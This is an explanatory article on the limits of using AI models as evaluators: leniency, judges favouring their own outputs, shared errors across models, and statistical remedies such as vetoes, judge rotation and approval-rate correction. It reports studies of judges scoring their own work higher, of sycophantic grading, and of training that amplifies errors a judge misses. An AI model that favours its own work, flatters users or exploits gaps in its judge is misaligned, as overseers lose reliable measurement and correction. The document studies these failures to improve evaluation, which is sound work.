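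To distinguish flattery from general agreeableness, each checkpoint would have to grade the same work with no author named, with the user named as the author, and with another model named as the author. If preference training lowers c only for the user's work, it has taught the model to flatter, whereas an equal drop for anonymous work would mean that the agreeableness has carried over into grading.

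## What goes wrong when one frontier model is the only evaluator?

A developer may use a single AI judge to rank systems, decide whether a system clears a pass mark, find rare failures, or supply the reward that trains another model. Leniency often does little harm to a ranking but can badly distort the other three uses. The judge may also favour its own answers or make the same mistakes as the systems it grades, and the developer is unlikely to notice either problem without a second set of verdicts.

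### Rankings survive a constant offset, but pass marks don't

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on the first step of military planning. In each of ten scenarios, the models read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief setting out the tasks, limits, risks and open questions. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements across the scenarios, such as keeping two separate missions apart, and GPT-5.6 checked each brief against the ones for its scenario.

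To find out how much the results depended on the judge, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade every brief and Claude Opus 5 regrade 216 of them. Both were more lenient than GPT-5.6 by roughly the same amount for every model, so the ranking barely changed. Rank correlations between pairs of judges were between 0.89 and 0.94.

The same offset would matter a great deal if a developer set a pass mark. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.574, Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, where a perfect brief scores 1. A judge that added 0.05 to every score would leave the three in the same order, but with a pass mark of 0.55, all three would pass instead of only Muse Spark.

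Showing which judge has the right standard requires expert labels. In MA-Bench, four trained planners graded a sample of 190 items, and GPT-5.6 agreed with their majority better than the two lenient judges did.

Leniency can vary, and as shown earlier, it can shrink the differences between systems. But the risk of a wrong ranking is greater when the judge treats one system differently from the others, and the most obvious case is a model judging its own output.

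### When the judge is also a contestant

To measure self-preference, a researcher has to separate it from the preference that a strong model's answers deserve.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure self-preference by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model, seeing the pair once in each order, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they gave it pairs of answers from other models and counted how often it chose a particular answer in both orders. The difference between the two rates is the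 paper's measure of self-preference.

The researchers also checked whether each model could judge at all, using 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers, and three were roughly neutral. The table shows one model from each group.

| Judge | Chose the clearly better answer | Chose its own equal answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
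|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.23 |

A judge can therefore be good at recognising quality and still be unfair in either direction. The paper calls the six self-favouring models "Machiavellian Judges", but the experiment did not test for strategy or intent.

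The measure also doesn't fully separate self-preference from taste. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will often choose its own answer over an equally good short one, but it would have chosen the same answer if another model had written it. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because it leaves out the judge's own answers and therefore their style. The definition of equal quality also depends on two AI judges. Human experts who grouped difficult examples by quality agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

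*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is two places.

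All eight judges favoured their own answers, but to very different degrees. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The next table gives the average place of each model's answers, calculated from the paper's published results. The last column shows how much higher or lower each model scored its own answers than the other judges did, on a separate 0-to-5 scale.

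| Model | Place given by the other judges | Place given by itself | Self-preference in places | Score given by itself, relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
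| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Self-preference on this scale can change which model wins. The full panel placed Claude Opus 5 first in 69% of rankings, but GPT-5.6 Terra preferred its own answer in 93.7% of comparisons with the other seven models. Even if all of Terra's losses had been to one competitor, that competitor would have beaten it on only 44% of the questions. If Terra had been the only judge, it would therefore have won head-to-head against every other model, including Opus.

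Terra's scores also show how self-preference differs from leniency. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it still ranked them near the top, so it must have scored other models' answers even more strictly. A developer who checked only whether Terra gave itself high scores would have missed the bias.

The more capable model had the larger self-preference at three of the four companies, all but Google. This is weak evidence about capability, because the researchers assigned the capability labels for this study, and the panel preferred the answers of the OpenAI model labeled less capable. Across all eight models, self-preference didn't follow the quality of a model's answers.

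Two remedies had little effect. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so they evidently favour their own work even without being told which answers are theirs. Removing the five scoring criteria and asking only for a ranking left the bias at 1.26 places on a smaller sample. Ansari and colleagues think the judges respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Judges also favoured answers from their own company's models about as much as their own, but the company figure included the judge's own answers, so it can't show whether judges favour the company's other models.

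The study can't show which judge is right because the physician review wasn't finished, so each judge is compared only with the average of the other seven. GPT-5.6 Sol might have detected merits in its own answers that the others missed, but it's very unlikely that all eight judges were more accurate about their own answers than the other seven were.

MA-Bench, however, found little sign that judges favor their own company's models. It compared the scores each of the three judges gave its own company's models with those another judge gave them, after allowing for general leniency. The differences ranged from −0.029 to +0.005 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, so the judges were, if anything, slightly harder on their own. A likely reason is that each judge had to decide whether a brief contained one specific point, which leaves less room for taste than ranking medical answers by overall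 quality.

### Looking for rare failures

Once a product works most of the time, the developer mainly wants to find the remaining failures. Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are failures and its only judge is the lenient one from earlier, which accepts 96% of valid outputs and catches 25% of invalid ones. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, the judge catches 50 of the 200 failures and passes the other 150. It also wrongly flags 4% of the 9,800 valid outputs, or 392, so only about 11% of the 442 outputs it flags are real failures.

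The next table compares it with two judges whose error rates come from experiments described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates are for feedback on student programs and Claude Opus 4.8's are for computer tasks, so the table shows what such rates would imply here and doesn't compare the two models.

| Judge's error rates | Failures caught (of 200) | Failures passed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
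|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 50 | 150 | 392 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on student programs | 107 | 93 | 1,588 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on computer tasks | 178 | 22 | 872 | 17% |

Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even the best of these judges raises about five false alarms for every real failure it catches. The stricter Gemini 2.5 Pro catches twice as many failures as the lenient judge, but a person would have to read almost 1,700 flagged outputs to find them.

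The lenient judge still helps find failures. The 442 outputs it flagged include 50 failures, while 442 outputs chosen at random would include about nine on average. But treating the other 9,558 outputs as safe is dangerous, because 1.6% of them are failures.

A lenient judge is even worse at tracking the failure rate over time. With these error rates, it would flag about 44 outputs in every 1,000 from this system, and 40 from a system that never failed. Chance typically moves the count by six or seven, so the developer couldn't tell the two systems apart. If the failure rate doubled to 4%, the count would rise only to about 48.

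Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. If a failure has a 75% chance of passing one check, it would have a 24% chance of passing five independent checks. But judges mostly repeat their earlier verdicts. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on the same pairs of answers, and two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for consistency, where 1 is perfect. Yet both were strongly biased towards one position. They compared every pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but one position won 69% of the time with Qwen and 62% with Gemini. A developer who tested either judge only by rerunning it would have found it very reliable and missed the bias.

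A model can also agree well with experts overall but poorly on the most serious failures. Some of MA-Bench's requirements describe a grave mistake that a brief should avoid. GPT-5.6's chance-corrected agreement with the planners was 0.54 across all expert-sample items that had a clear majority, but 0.21 on the 22 items about the gravest mistakes. On those 22 items, GPT-5.6 reported the mistake ten times and the planners twice. The planners' notes suggest that confusing instructions explain part of the gap, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. Still, agreement was lower on these items than on any other kind, although 22 is a small sample.

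### How many expert labels can a judge save?

A developer could keep the judge but correct its results with some expert labels. Shen and colleagues propose one way to do this, and note that most developers treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on informal fixes, such as asking the question in several ways.

In a typical correction, the judge grades a very large number of outputs and experts label a random sample of them. The sample shows how often the judge errs in each direction, and the developer uses this to adjust the approval rate. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If the developer would need n expert labels without a judge, then the number needed for the same precision with one is about

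n · (1 − ρ²)

A perfect judge has a ρ of 1, so in principle it needs no further labels. A judge that approves at random has a ρ of 0 and saves nothing. In the terms used earlier,

ρ² = (TPR + TNR − 1)² · g(1 − g) / [P(1 − P)]

where g is the share of outputs that are valid and P is the share that the judge approves. For the lenient judge and a 2% failure rate, ρ² is 0.02. The developer would need 980 expert labels instead of 1,000. With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates on computer tasks, the figure would be about 870. A developer who already knows something about the judge's error rates on this kind of work can save more, which is the idea behind the method of Shen and colleagues.

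*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This limit usually applies when a company tests a new model that is better than any existing judge, or has its best model grade itself.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model and a judge answer the same yes-or-no questions, each with accuracy a, and the judge approves the model's answer when it matches its own and flags it otherwise. The judge catches an error when it is right and the model is wrong, and raises a false alarm when the reverse is true. Because the two are equally accurate, these cases are equally common, so at best half of the judge's flags are false. Even if the judge catches every error, the formula gives the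 share of expert labels still needed as 1/(2a), which is never less than one half.

The saving is smaller when the judge misses some errors. The table shows the case where the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time.

| Share of the model's errors that the judge catches | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 556 |
| 90% (their errors are unrelated) | 610 |
| 50% | 802 |
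| 25% | 906 |
| 0% (they make the same errors) | 1,000 |

The limit doesn't apply when a strong judge grades a clearly weaker model, so a frontier model could save many more labels there. It also concerns only the number of labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy, and a judge that saves few labels might still find useful examples of failure. The table shows that a judge's value depends not only on its accuracy, which is 90% in every row, but also on whether it fails on the same questions as the model.

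### Strong models make similar mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a measure of shared errors has to account for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models get wrong and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

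The paper found that models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that the paper covered more than 350 models and that strong models' errors were correlated even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a related measure that also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probability each model gives to every option. It too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

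A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes, but when it grades another capable model, a larger share of its remaining mistakes are likely to be ones the other model has made too. This weakens the argument for using the strongest model as the judge. However, part of the correlation may come from the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and that good models may choose them for that reason.

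Rao and Callison-Burch looked for errors that models share when they grade. They compared three fast commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with two "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five graded the same 5,003 items, which included student essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers with human marks.

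The decision models and the commercial models often made the same errors, although the researchers had expected such different designs to fail in different places. On the items that Jev, one of the decision models, got wrong with the most confidence, the commercial models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been unrelated. On the other decision model's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated the errors too.

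Jev and all three commercial models gave lower average marks than the human raters on six of the seven sets of work marked on a scale, so their errors weren't generally lenient. This suggests another explanation, which Rao and Callison-Burch also raise. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, and every judge would miss those in the same way. Some human marks may also be wrong, particularly where every model confidently disagrees with them. The 96% figure is therefore good evidence that the judges behave alike, but weaker evidence that they are all mistaken.

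Shared errors are even harder to find when a developer uses one company's models throughout. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a project in which every agent and every judge came from one model family. The paper acknowledges that its results can't separate faults of AI judges in general from faults of that family. Human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 examples used as the standard for code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. If that model made the same errors as the judges, the comparison would count those errors as agreement.

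### Agreement on averages, disagreement on single outputs

Developers sometimes justify using a single judge by showing that other strong models agree with it. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) show in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* how much that justification depends on what the judges agree about. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 give scores out of 10 to the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. They repeated this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

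When the researchers averaged each model's scores over the 100 tasks, the judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But their scores for individual pieces by the same model had an average correlation of only 0.72. A stricter measure of agreement, which also falls when one judge consistently scores higher than another, was 0.67.

The two main figures aren't directly comparable, and we should expect a gap of this kind between them. Averaging over 100 tasks cancels most of the disagreement about individual pieces. The models' average scores also ranged widely, from 1.2 to 7.8, so the judges would have had to disagree badly to rank them differently. The correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that any of the three judges could rank these models, but very little evidence that a judge's verdict on one piece of writing is right.

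A correlation of 0.72 between two judges still leaves a lot of disagreement about single outputs. Suppose each judge passes the half of the pieces it scores higher. If their scores follow a bell curve, they will reach opposite verdicts on about 24% of the pieces. A developer using only one of these judges would get a clear verdict on every piece and wouldn't see this disagreement.

The judges also tended to agree less about better models. The correlation was only 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average score. Song and colleagues conclude that judges rely on surface features such as fluency and formatting, which let them recognise bad writing but not compare good writing. That is plausible, but a good model's work may also vary less in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the judges were just as careful. The weakest model also had one of the lowest correlations, at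 0.60.

One example supports the researchers' interpretation and also shows that judges can agree and be wrong. A model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering paid school tutoring in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its professional format and confident projections. None mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. The researchers then had each judge write down background information on the subject before scoring. GPT-5.1 now gave the pitch 3.7 and Claude gave it 6.5, and both identified the problem, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. At least two of the judges evidently had the relevant information but hadn't used it in their first scores. Asking all three for an ordinary score would have misled a developer as much as asking one.

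Much of the agreement also came from the scoring criteria. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the average correlation between judges' scores was about 0.24 for work by two of the models. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as style and structure, raised it to about 0.62. People also agree more when they mark the same things, so this increase doesn't show that the shared headings made the scores less accurate. Without human marks for comparison, we can't tell from this study which scores were better.

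### When the judge supplies the reward

In training, a judge's verdict on each output affects what the model learns, so high agreement on averages offers little reassurance. Training also changes the outputs the judge sees. If training works well, the model makes fewer of the errors the judge catches, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the judge misses.

With the lenient judge and a 2% failure rate, 1.6% of approved outputs are failures. If training taught the model to produce only outputs like the approved ones, its failure rate would fall slightly, from 2% to 1.6%. If the developer then tested the model with the same judge, and the judge repeated its verdicts, it would approve every output, and the measured failure rate would be zero. The judge's TNR would also be zero, even though the judge hadn't changed, because the only remaining failures would be ones it approves.

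The real result could be worse, because if some errors are easier to produce than good work and the judge regularly passes them, training will make them more common. Error rates that a developer measured before training are therefore a poor guide to how the judge will perform afterwards.

Song and colleagues report a small experiment in which they trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned from ordinary AI judgments, and the other from judgments made after the judge had written down what it knew about the subject. Quality peaked after 400 training steps and then declined with the ordinary judgments, but held up until step 1,200 with the others. The researchers call the result preliminary, and without human ratings it is hard to know how well their measure reflects actual quality. But the result fits the general pattern that a flaw in the judge does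 more damage the longer a model trains on its judgments.

### The case for a single judge

Despite these problems, the main advantage of using one judge is that every system faces the same standard. In MA-Bench, switching to a more lenient judge left the ranking unchanged only because the same judge graded every model. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had graded half the models and GPT-5.6 the other half, the models Gemini graded would have gained an unearned lead.

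A developer who wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's needs to use the same judge, prompt and criteria for both, because changing the judge can change the scores even if the system hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that a change of judge would probably affect absolute scores more than comparisons between answers. Using the same model name may not be enough, because a company can update the model behind a name that has no version date. Rao and Callison-Burch used names of this kind for their commercial judges.

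Cost is a stronger argument against relying only on people than against adding a second judge. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, including $14.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and estimated that human marks would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. Using one model instead of two would have saved little by comparison, though the saving could matter more for a developer who grades millions of outputs a day.

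Adding judges doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, agreed with people 68.8% of the time. A majority vote of the five best judges agreed 68.2% of the time, and a vote of all twelve, including several small and weak models, agreed only 63.7% of the time. We would expect this if the judges share many mistakes, because a majority vote can correct an error only when most of the judges don't make it.

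None of these judges did especially well. Always giving the most common human answer would have been right 66.0% of the time, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage is much larger on a measure that weights each possible answer equally. The developer would also have needed the human preferences to know which of the twelve judges was best. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored its own family, so using a single judge to rank models from that family would still be risky.

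The best evidence for a single judge comes from MA-Bench. Its four planners often disagreed, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.42. Adding GPT-5.6 as a fifth grader changed this to 0.41, so by this measure it fitted in about as well as another planner would have. But MA-Bench had fixed the requirements in advance and chosen GPT-5.6 by testing candidates against the planners' verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 failed the same test. A developer who had picked Claude Opus 5 because it was the best of the three at writing the briefs would have had the judge that agreed least with the planners.

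## What works better than one capable judge?

Giving the judge a correct answer, where one exists, can help more than switching to a stronger model. Otherwise, a developer can combine several judges, correct their totals statistically or retrain one of them. These remedies fix different faults, and nearly all of them need some human-labelled outputs.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it costs | What it leaves |
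|---|---|---|---|
| Give the judge an answer key | Errors due to missing knowledge | Writing a correct key | Work with no single right answer |
| Let a few judges veto an output | Some errors that a majority would pass | Several verdicts per output, and labels to set the threshold | Errors that nearly every judge misses |
| Rotate judges | Scores that depend on which judge was chosen | No extra verdicts | Leniency that all the judges share |
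| Correct the totals | Bias in the overall approval rate | Labelled outputs | Wrong verdicts on single outputs |
| Retrain the judge | Its standards on one kind of work | Many labelled examples, and the training | Faults in the labels, and other kinds of work |

### An answer key can matter more than the judge

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much a judge's capability matters once it has a good scoring guide. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded every answer three times. For 18 of the questions, the graders had a rubric that set out how many marks each level of performance earned, usually with the official answer.

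Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised Luna's exam score from 79% to 93% but hardly changed the marks it gave as a judge. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the stronger models from the same companies, gave almost the same marks as the cheap judges.

The 0.2% figure shows that the judges agreed, but it would have been just as low if all six had been equally generous. No person graded the answers, so Lin added two artificial answer sheets as a check. The judges gave the blank sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers at least 90% of the marks in 285 of 288. This rules out a judge that approves everything, but a blank page is much easier to reject than a plausible wrong answer. Even the weakest set of real answers averaged 79%, so the study provides little evidence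 of how the judges treat bad work.

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the judges regrade answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. Reliability, the share of variance in marks that comes from differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria and mark levels. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and marks rose by about 7% of the total available. More reasoning effort then began to bring the judges' marks closer to their full-rubric marks.

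The judges could still tell the answers apart on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions they could not settle without the key, the spread of marks shrank to about a third its former size. This fits the earlier finding that a judge needs the most knowledge when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. But only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the writers, so another set of questions could give a noticeably different result.

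This remedy did not work for the essays, which had no official answer. With or without a rubric, the six writers' marks differed by no more than 4% of the total. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

An answer key also doesn't guarantee good grading. In the Polish legal exam described earlier, GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis but still overlooked most of the weaknesses that the human examiners found.

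### Telling a judge to be strict can backfire

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM grades with human marks on a practical computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had graded each student out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 on average.

The reference solution again mattered more than the rest of the guidance for Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model. Flash-Lite marked students 1.8 points below the human average with the solution and 3.3 points above it without. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of marks changed its average error by no more than 0.12 points. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had marked far too low, did better without the solution, and its average error fell from 7.5 points to 4.4.

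The researchers also tried to reduce leniency by telling the judge to be strict. They described the model as a harsh teaching assistant, asked for the lowest defensible score on faulty work, and added "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

Of 17 open-weight models, 14 ended up with an average error of at least 8 points, about three times the gap between the human graders. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave students an average score of zero. The strongest commercial models did better but also became less accurate. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2.

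The harsh tone contributed little to the failures. When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the two rules, Mistral still failed to grade. The ban on partial credit also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which told the models to award it. In two runs the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros had written reasons listing partial credit. Conflicting instructions don't explain every failure, though, because removing the breakdown of partial marks made the problem worse in all five model families tested.

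On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had marked this exam too generously, so marking more harshly brought some of them closer to the human marks. An instruction to be strict can make a judge much harsher, and a developer can find out whether the new level of strictness is right only by testing the judge on the work in question.

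### Majority votes and vetoes

Another option is to leave each judge as it is and combine the verdicts. Jain and colleagues tried this with their fourteen judges of feedback on student programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most judges missed most of them and a majority seldom caught the same one.

The researchers then tried a minority veto, which rejected a comment if any four of the fourteen judges called it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. If these rates held for all 5,973 labelled comments, the veto would catch about 140 of the 453 invalid ones, compared with about 87 for the majority vote. It would still accept more than 300 invalid comments and reject about 250 valid ones.

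Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught more errors than the veto did (53.5%), but it also rejected far more valid comments. If the bell curves for valid and invalid comments are equally wide, d′ is about 1.2 for the veto and 1.07 for Gemini. The two therefore differ mostly in how readily they reject comments, and adding thirteen judges did little to help tell valid comments from invalid ones.

The veto estimated the overall quality of each model's feedback more accurately than the majority vote. Its largest error across the six labelled models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. Both figures were calculated after the researchers had repaired many missing verdicts. Before the repair, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, because it treated a comment as invalid unless eight judges had approved it, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. The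 veto counted only actual rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

The veto's totals are accurate partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. It passes about 310 invalid comments and rejects about 250 valid ones, a net error of roughly one percentage point. With the same error rates, a much weaker system with only 60% of its comments valid would receive about 85% approval. The researchers also needed labelled comments to find that four votes was the best threshold.

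### Why averaging keeps some kinds of leniency

If judges give marks, an evaluator can average those marks instead. Suppose each judge's mark is the true quality plus three errors: a bias that all the judges share, the judge's own offset, and random noise. Averaging more judges reduces the noise. The offsets cancel only if some judges are too strict and others too lenient by similar amounts, and the shared bias doesn't shrink. If two of three judges are accurate and the third gives 1.5 points too many, the average is half a point too high however many outputs they grade.

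This happened when Keeman and Keeman averaged their three commercial judges. On crisis handling, Gemini 2.5 Flash's leniency outweighed the slight strictness of the other two, so the judges' average score was 0.26 points above the psychologist's. For the chatbot reply that failed to get help for a user at immediate risk of self-harm, the judges' average was above 3 out of 5 for crisis handling and above 4 for empathy.

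Taking the median of the three marks would limit the influence of one unusual judge. It wouldn't have corrected the empathy score, because all three judges gave 4 or 5 where the psychologist gave 0. Larger panels have the same problem because strong models' errors are correlated.

More judges may also add little when a single judge is already reliable. In Lin's study, where the judges usually had rubrics, average reliability was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for the panel of six. The worst pair scored 0.869, so a larger panel mainly protected against an unlucky choice of judges.

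### Rotating the judges

A panel of five judges normally costs five times as much as one judge. Zhu and colleagues propose CyclicJudge, which avoids the extra cost by dividing the questions among the judges. With 80 questions and five judges, the developer shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in a repeating order, so each judge grades 16. Every system receives the same mix of strict and lenient judges, and the developer pays for 80 verdicts per system, as with one judge.

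To compare rotation with other arrangements, the researchers split the variance of a system's score into parts. Let σ_β² be the variance between repeated answers to the same question, σ_γ² the variance between the judges' average offsets, and σ_ε² the remaining noise. There are n questions, K judges in the panel and B verdicts per question. Leaving out the variance due to the choice of questions, the variance of the final score is

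One judge for everything: σ_γ² + (σ_β² + σ_ε²)/(nB)

A random judge for each answer: (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²)/(nB)

All K judges on each answer: (Kσ_β² + σ_ε²)/(nB)

Rotation: (σ_β² + σ_ε²)/(nB)

With one judge, asking more questions never reduces σ_γ², because that term isn't divided by the number of questions. Rotating the judges removes it completely when each grades an equal share of the answers. Having all five judges grade each answer also removes it, but the same budget then covers only a fifth as many answers.

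For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-bench, the estimated variances are σ_β² = 0.266, σ_γ² = 0.947 and σ_ε² = 1.486. With 80 questions and five verdicts on each, the typical error is 0.98 points out of 10 for one judge, 0.08 for randomly chosen judges and 0.07 for rotation. Most of the gain therefore comes from using several judges, and rotation adds a little more.

The researchers also checked how often each arrangement ranked a different model first than the full panel did. On MT-bench, with the same number of verdicts, one judge did so 51% of the time, random judges 33%, all five judges 27%, and rotation 20%. On the mental-health test, one judge did so 20% of the time, and every arrangement with several judges always chose the same top model as the panel.

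These errors are measured from the panel's average, which may itself be wrong. Averaging does not remove a bias that all five judges share, and it removes only part of a judge's favour for its own work. On the mental-health test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.33 from the other four judges and 4.43 when its own marks were included.

Rotation is also a poor way to decide whether a single output passes. Only one judge still scores each output, so a borderline report might pass or fail depending on which judge scored it.

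### Working back from the approval rate

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, they can estimate a system's true quality from how often the judge approves its work. The calculation runs the earlier approval formula in reverse:

P = g·TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain g, the share of valid outputs, gives

P = (1 − TNR) + g(TPR + TNR − 1)

and solving for g gives

g = (P − 1 + TNR) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

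Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, approves 87.6% of a system's summaries. Then g = (0.876 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.60, so only 60% of the summaries are valid.

The denominator is Youden's J, the slope that connects true quality to approval. At a slope of 0.21, each percentage point added to P adds 1/0.21, or 4.76, points to g. If the judge grades 1,000 of these summaries, chance alone typically moves P by about one point. The next table shows the effect for three sets of error rates discussed earlier.

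| Judge's error rates | Slope | Change in g for each point in P |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 0.21 | 4.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on student programs | 0.37 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on computer tasks | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Mistakes in the judge's estimated error rates can distort the result even more. A developer who estimates the lenient judge's TNR from 15 invalid outputs will typically be wrong by about 11 percentage points. The system's true quality is 60%, but the formula gives 16% if the developer estimates the TNR as 0.14 instead of 0.25, and 74% if they estimate it as 0.36.

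The correction is more stable when the system is good. If 93% of outputs are valid, the same two mistakes give estimates of 85% and 95%. An error in the TNR changes g in proportion to (1 − g), the share of invalid outputs, and an error in the TPR changes it in proportion to g. So when failures are rare, it matters more to know how often the judge rejects good work than how often it accepts bad work.

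### Borrowing error rates from systems already labelled

A developer who has labelled the output of older systems can use those labels to correct the results for a new one. Jain and colleagues did this with a regression on the 196 approval rates that their fourteen judges gave the fourteen models. The regression estimates each model's quality and each judge's true positive and true negative rates together, for a total of 42 numbers.

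It fits values so that the approval formula reproduces the observed approval rates and the estimates stay close to the quality and error rates that experts measured on the labelled models. The researchers gave errors in TNR ten times as much weight as errors in TPR, which worked best in their tests.

With one labelled model, the regression was about as accurate as the veto. With five, its error on the remaining model averaged 1.2 percentage points over six tests, each with a different model left out. Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement on the veto's 2.8 points, but 2.8 is the veto's worst result across the six models, not an average. The regression still seems better, because on the unrepaired data, with four or more labelled models, even its worst error was smaller than the veto's worst error of 4.4 points.

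A simple guess also does fairly well here, because the six models were so similar. Experts found between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's comments valid. Guessing that the remaining model matches the average of the other five, without using any judges, gives an average error of about 2.3 percentage points, and the regression roughly halves that. A stronger test would include models of much more varied quality.

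The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system, which was questioned earlier. If 60% of a new system's outputs are valid and the lenient judge catches only 15% of its errors instead of 25%, the judge will approve 91.6% of all the outputs, and the corrected estimate of valid outputs will be 79%.

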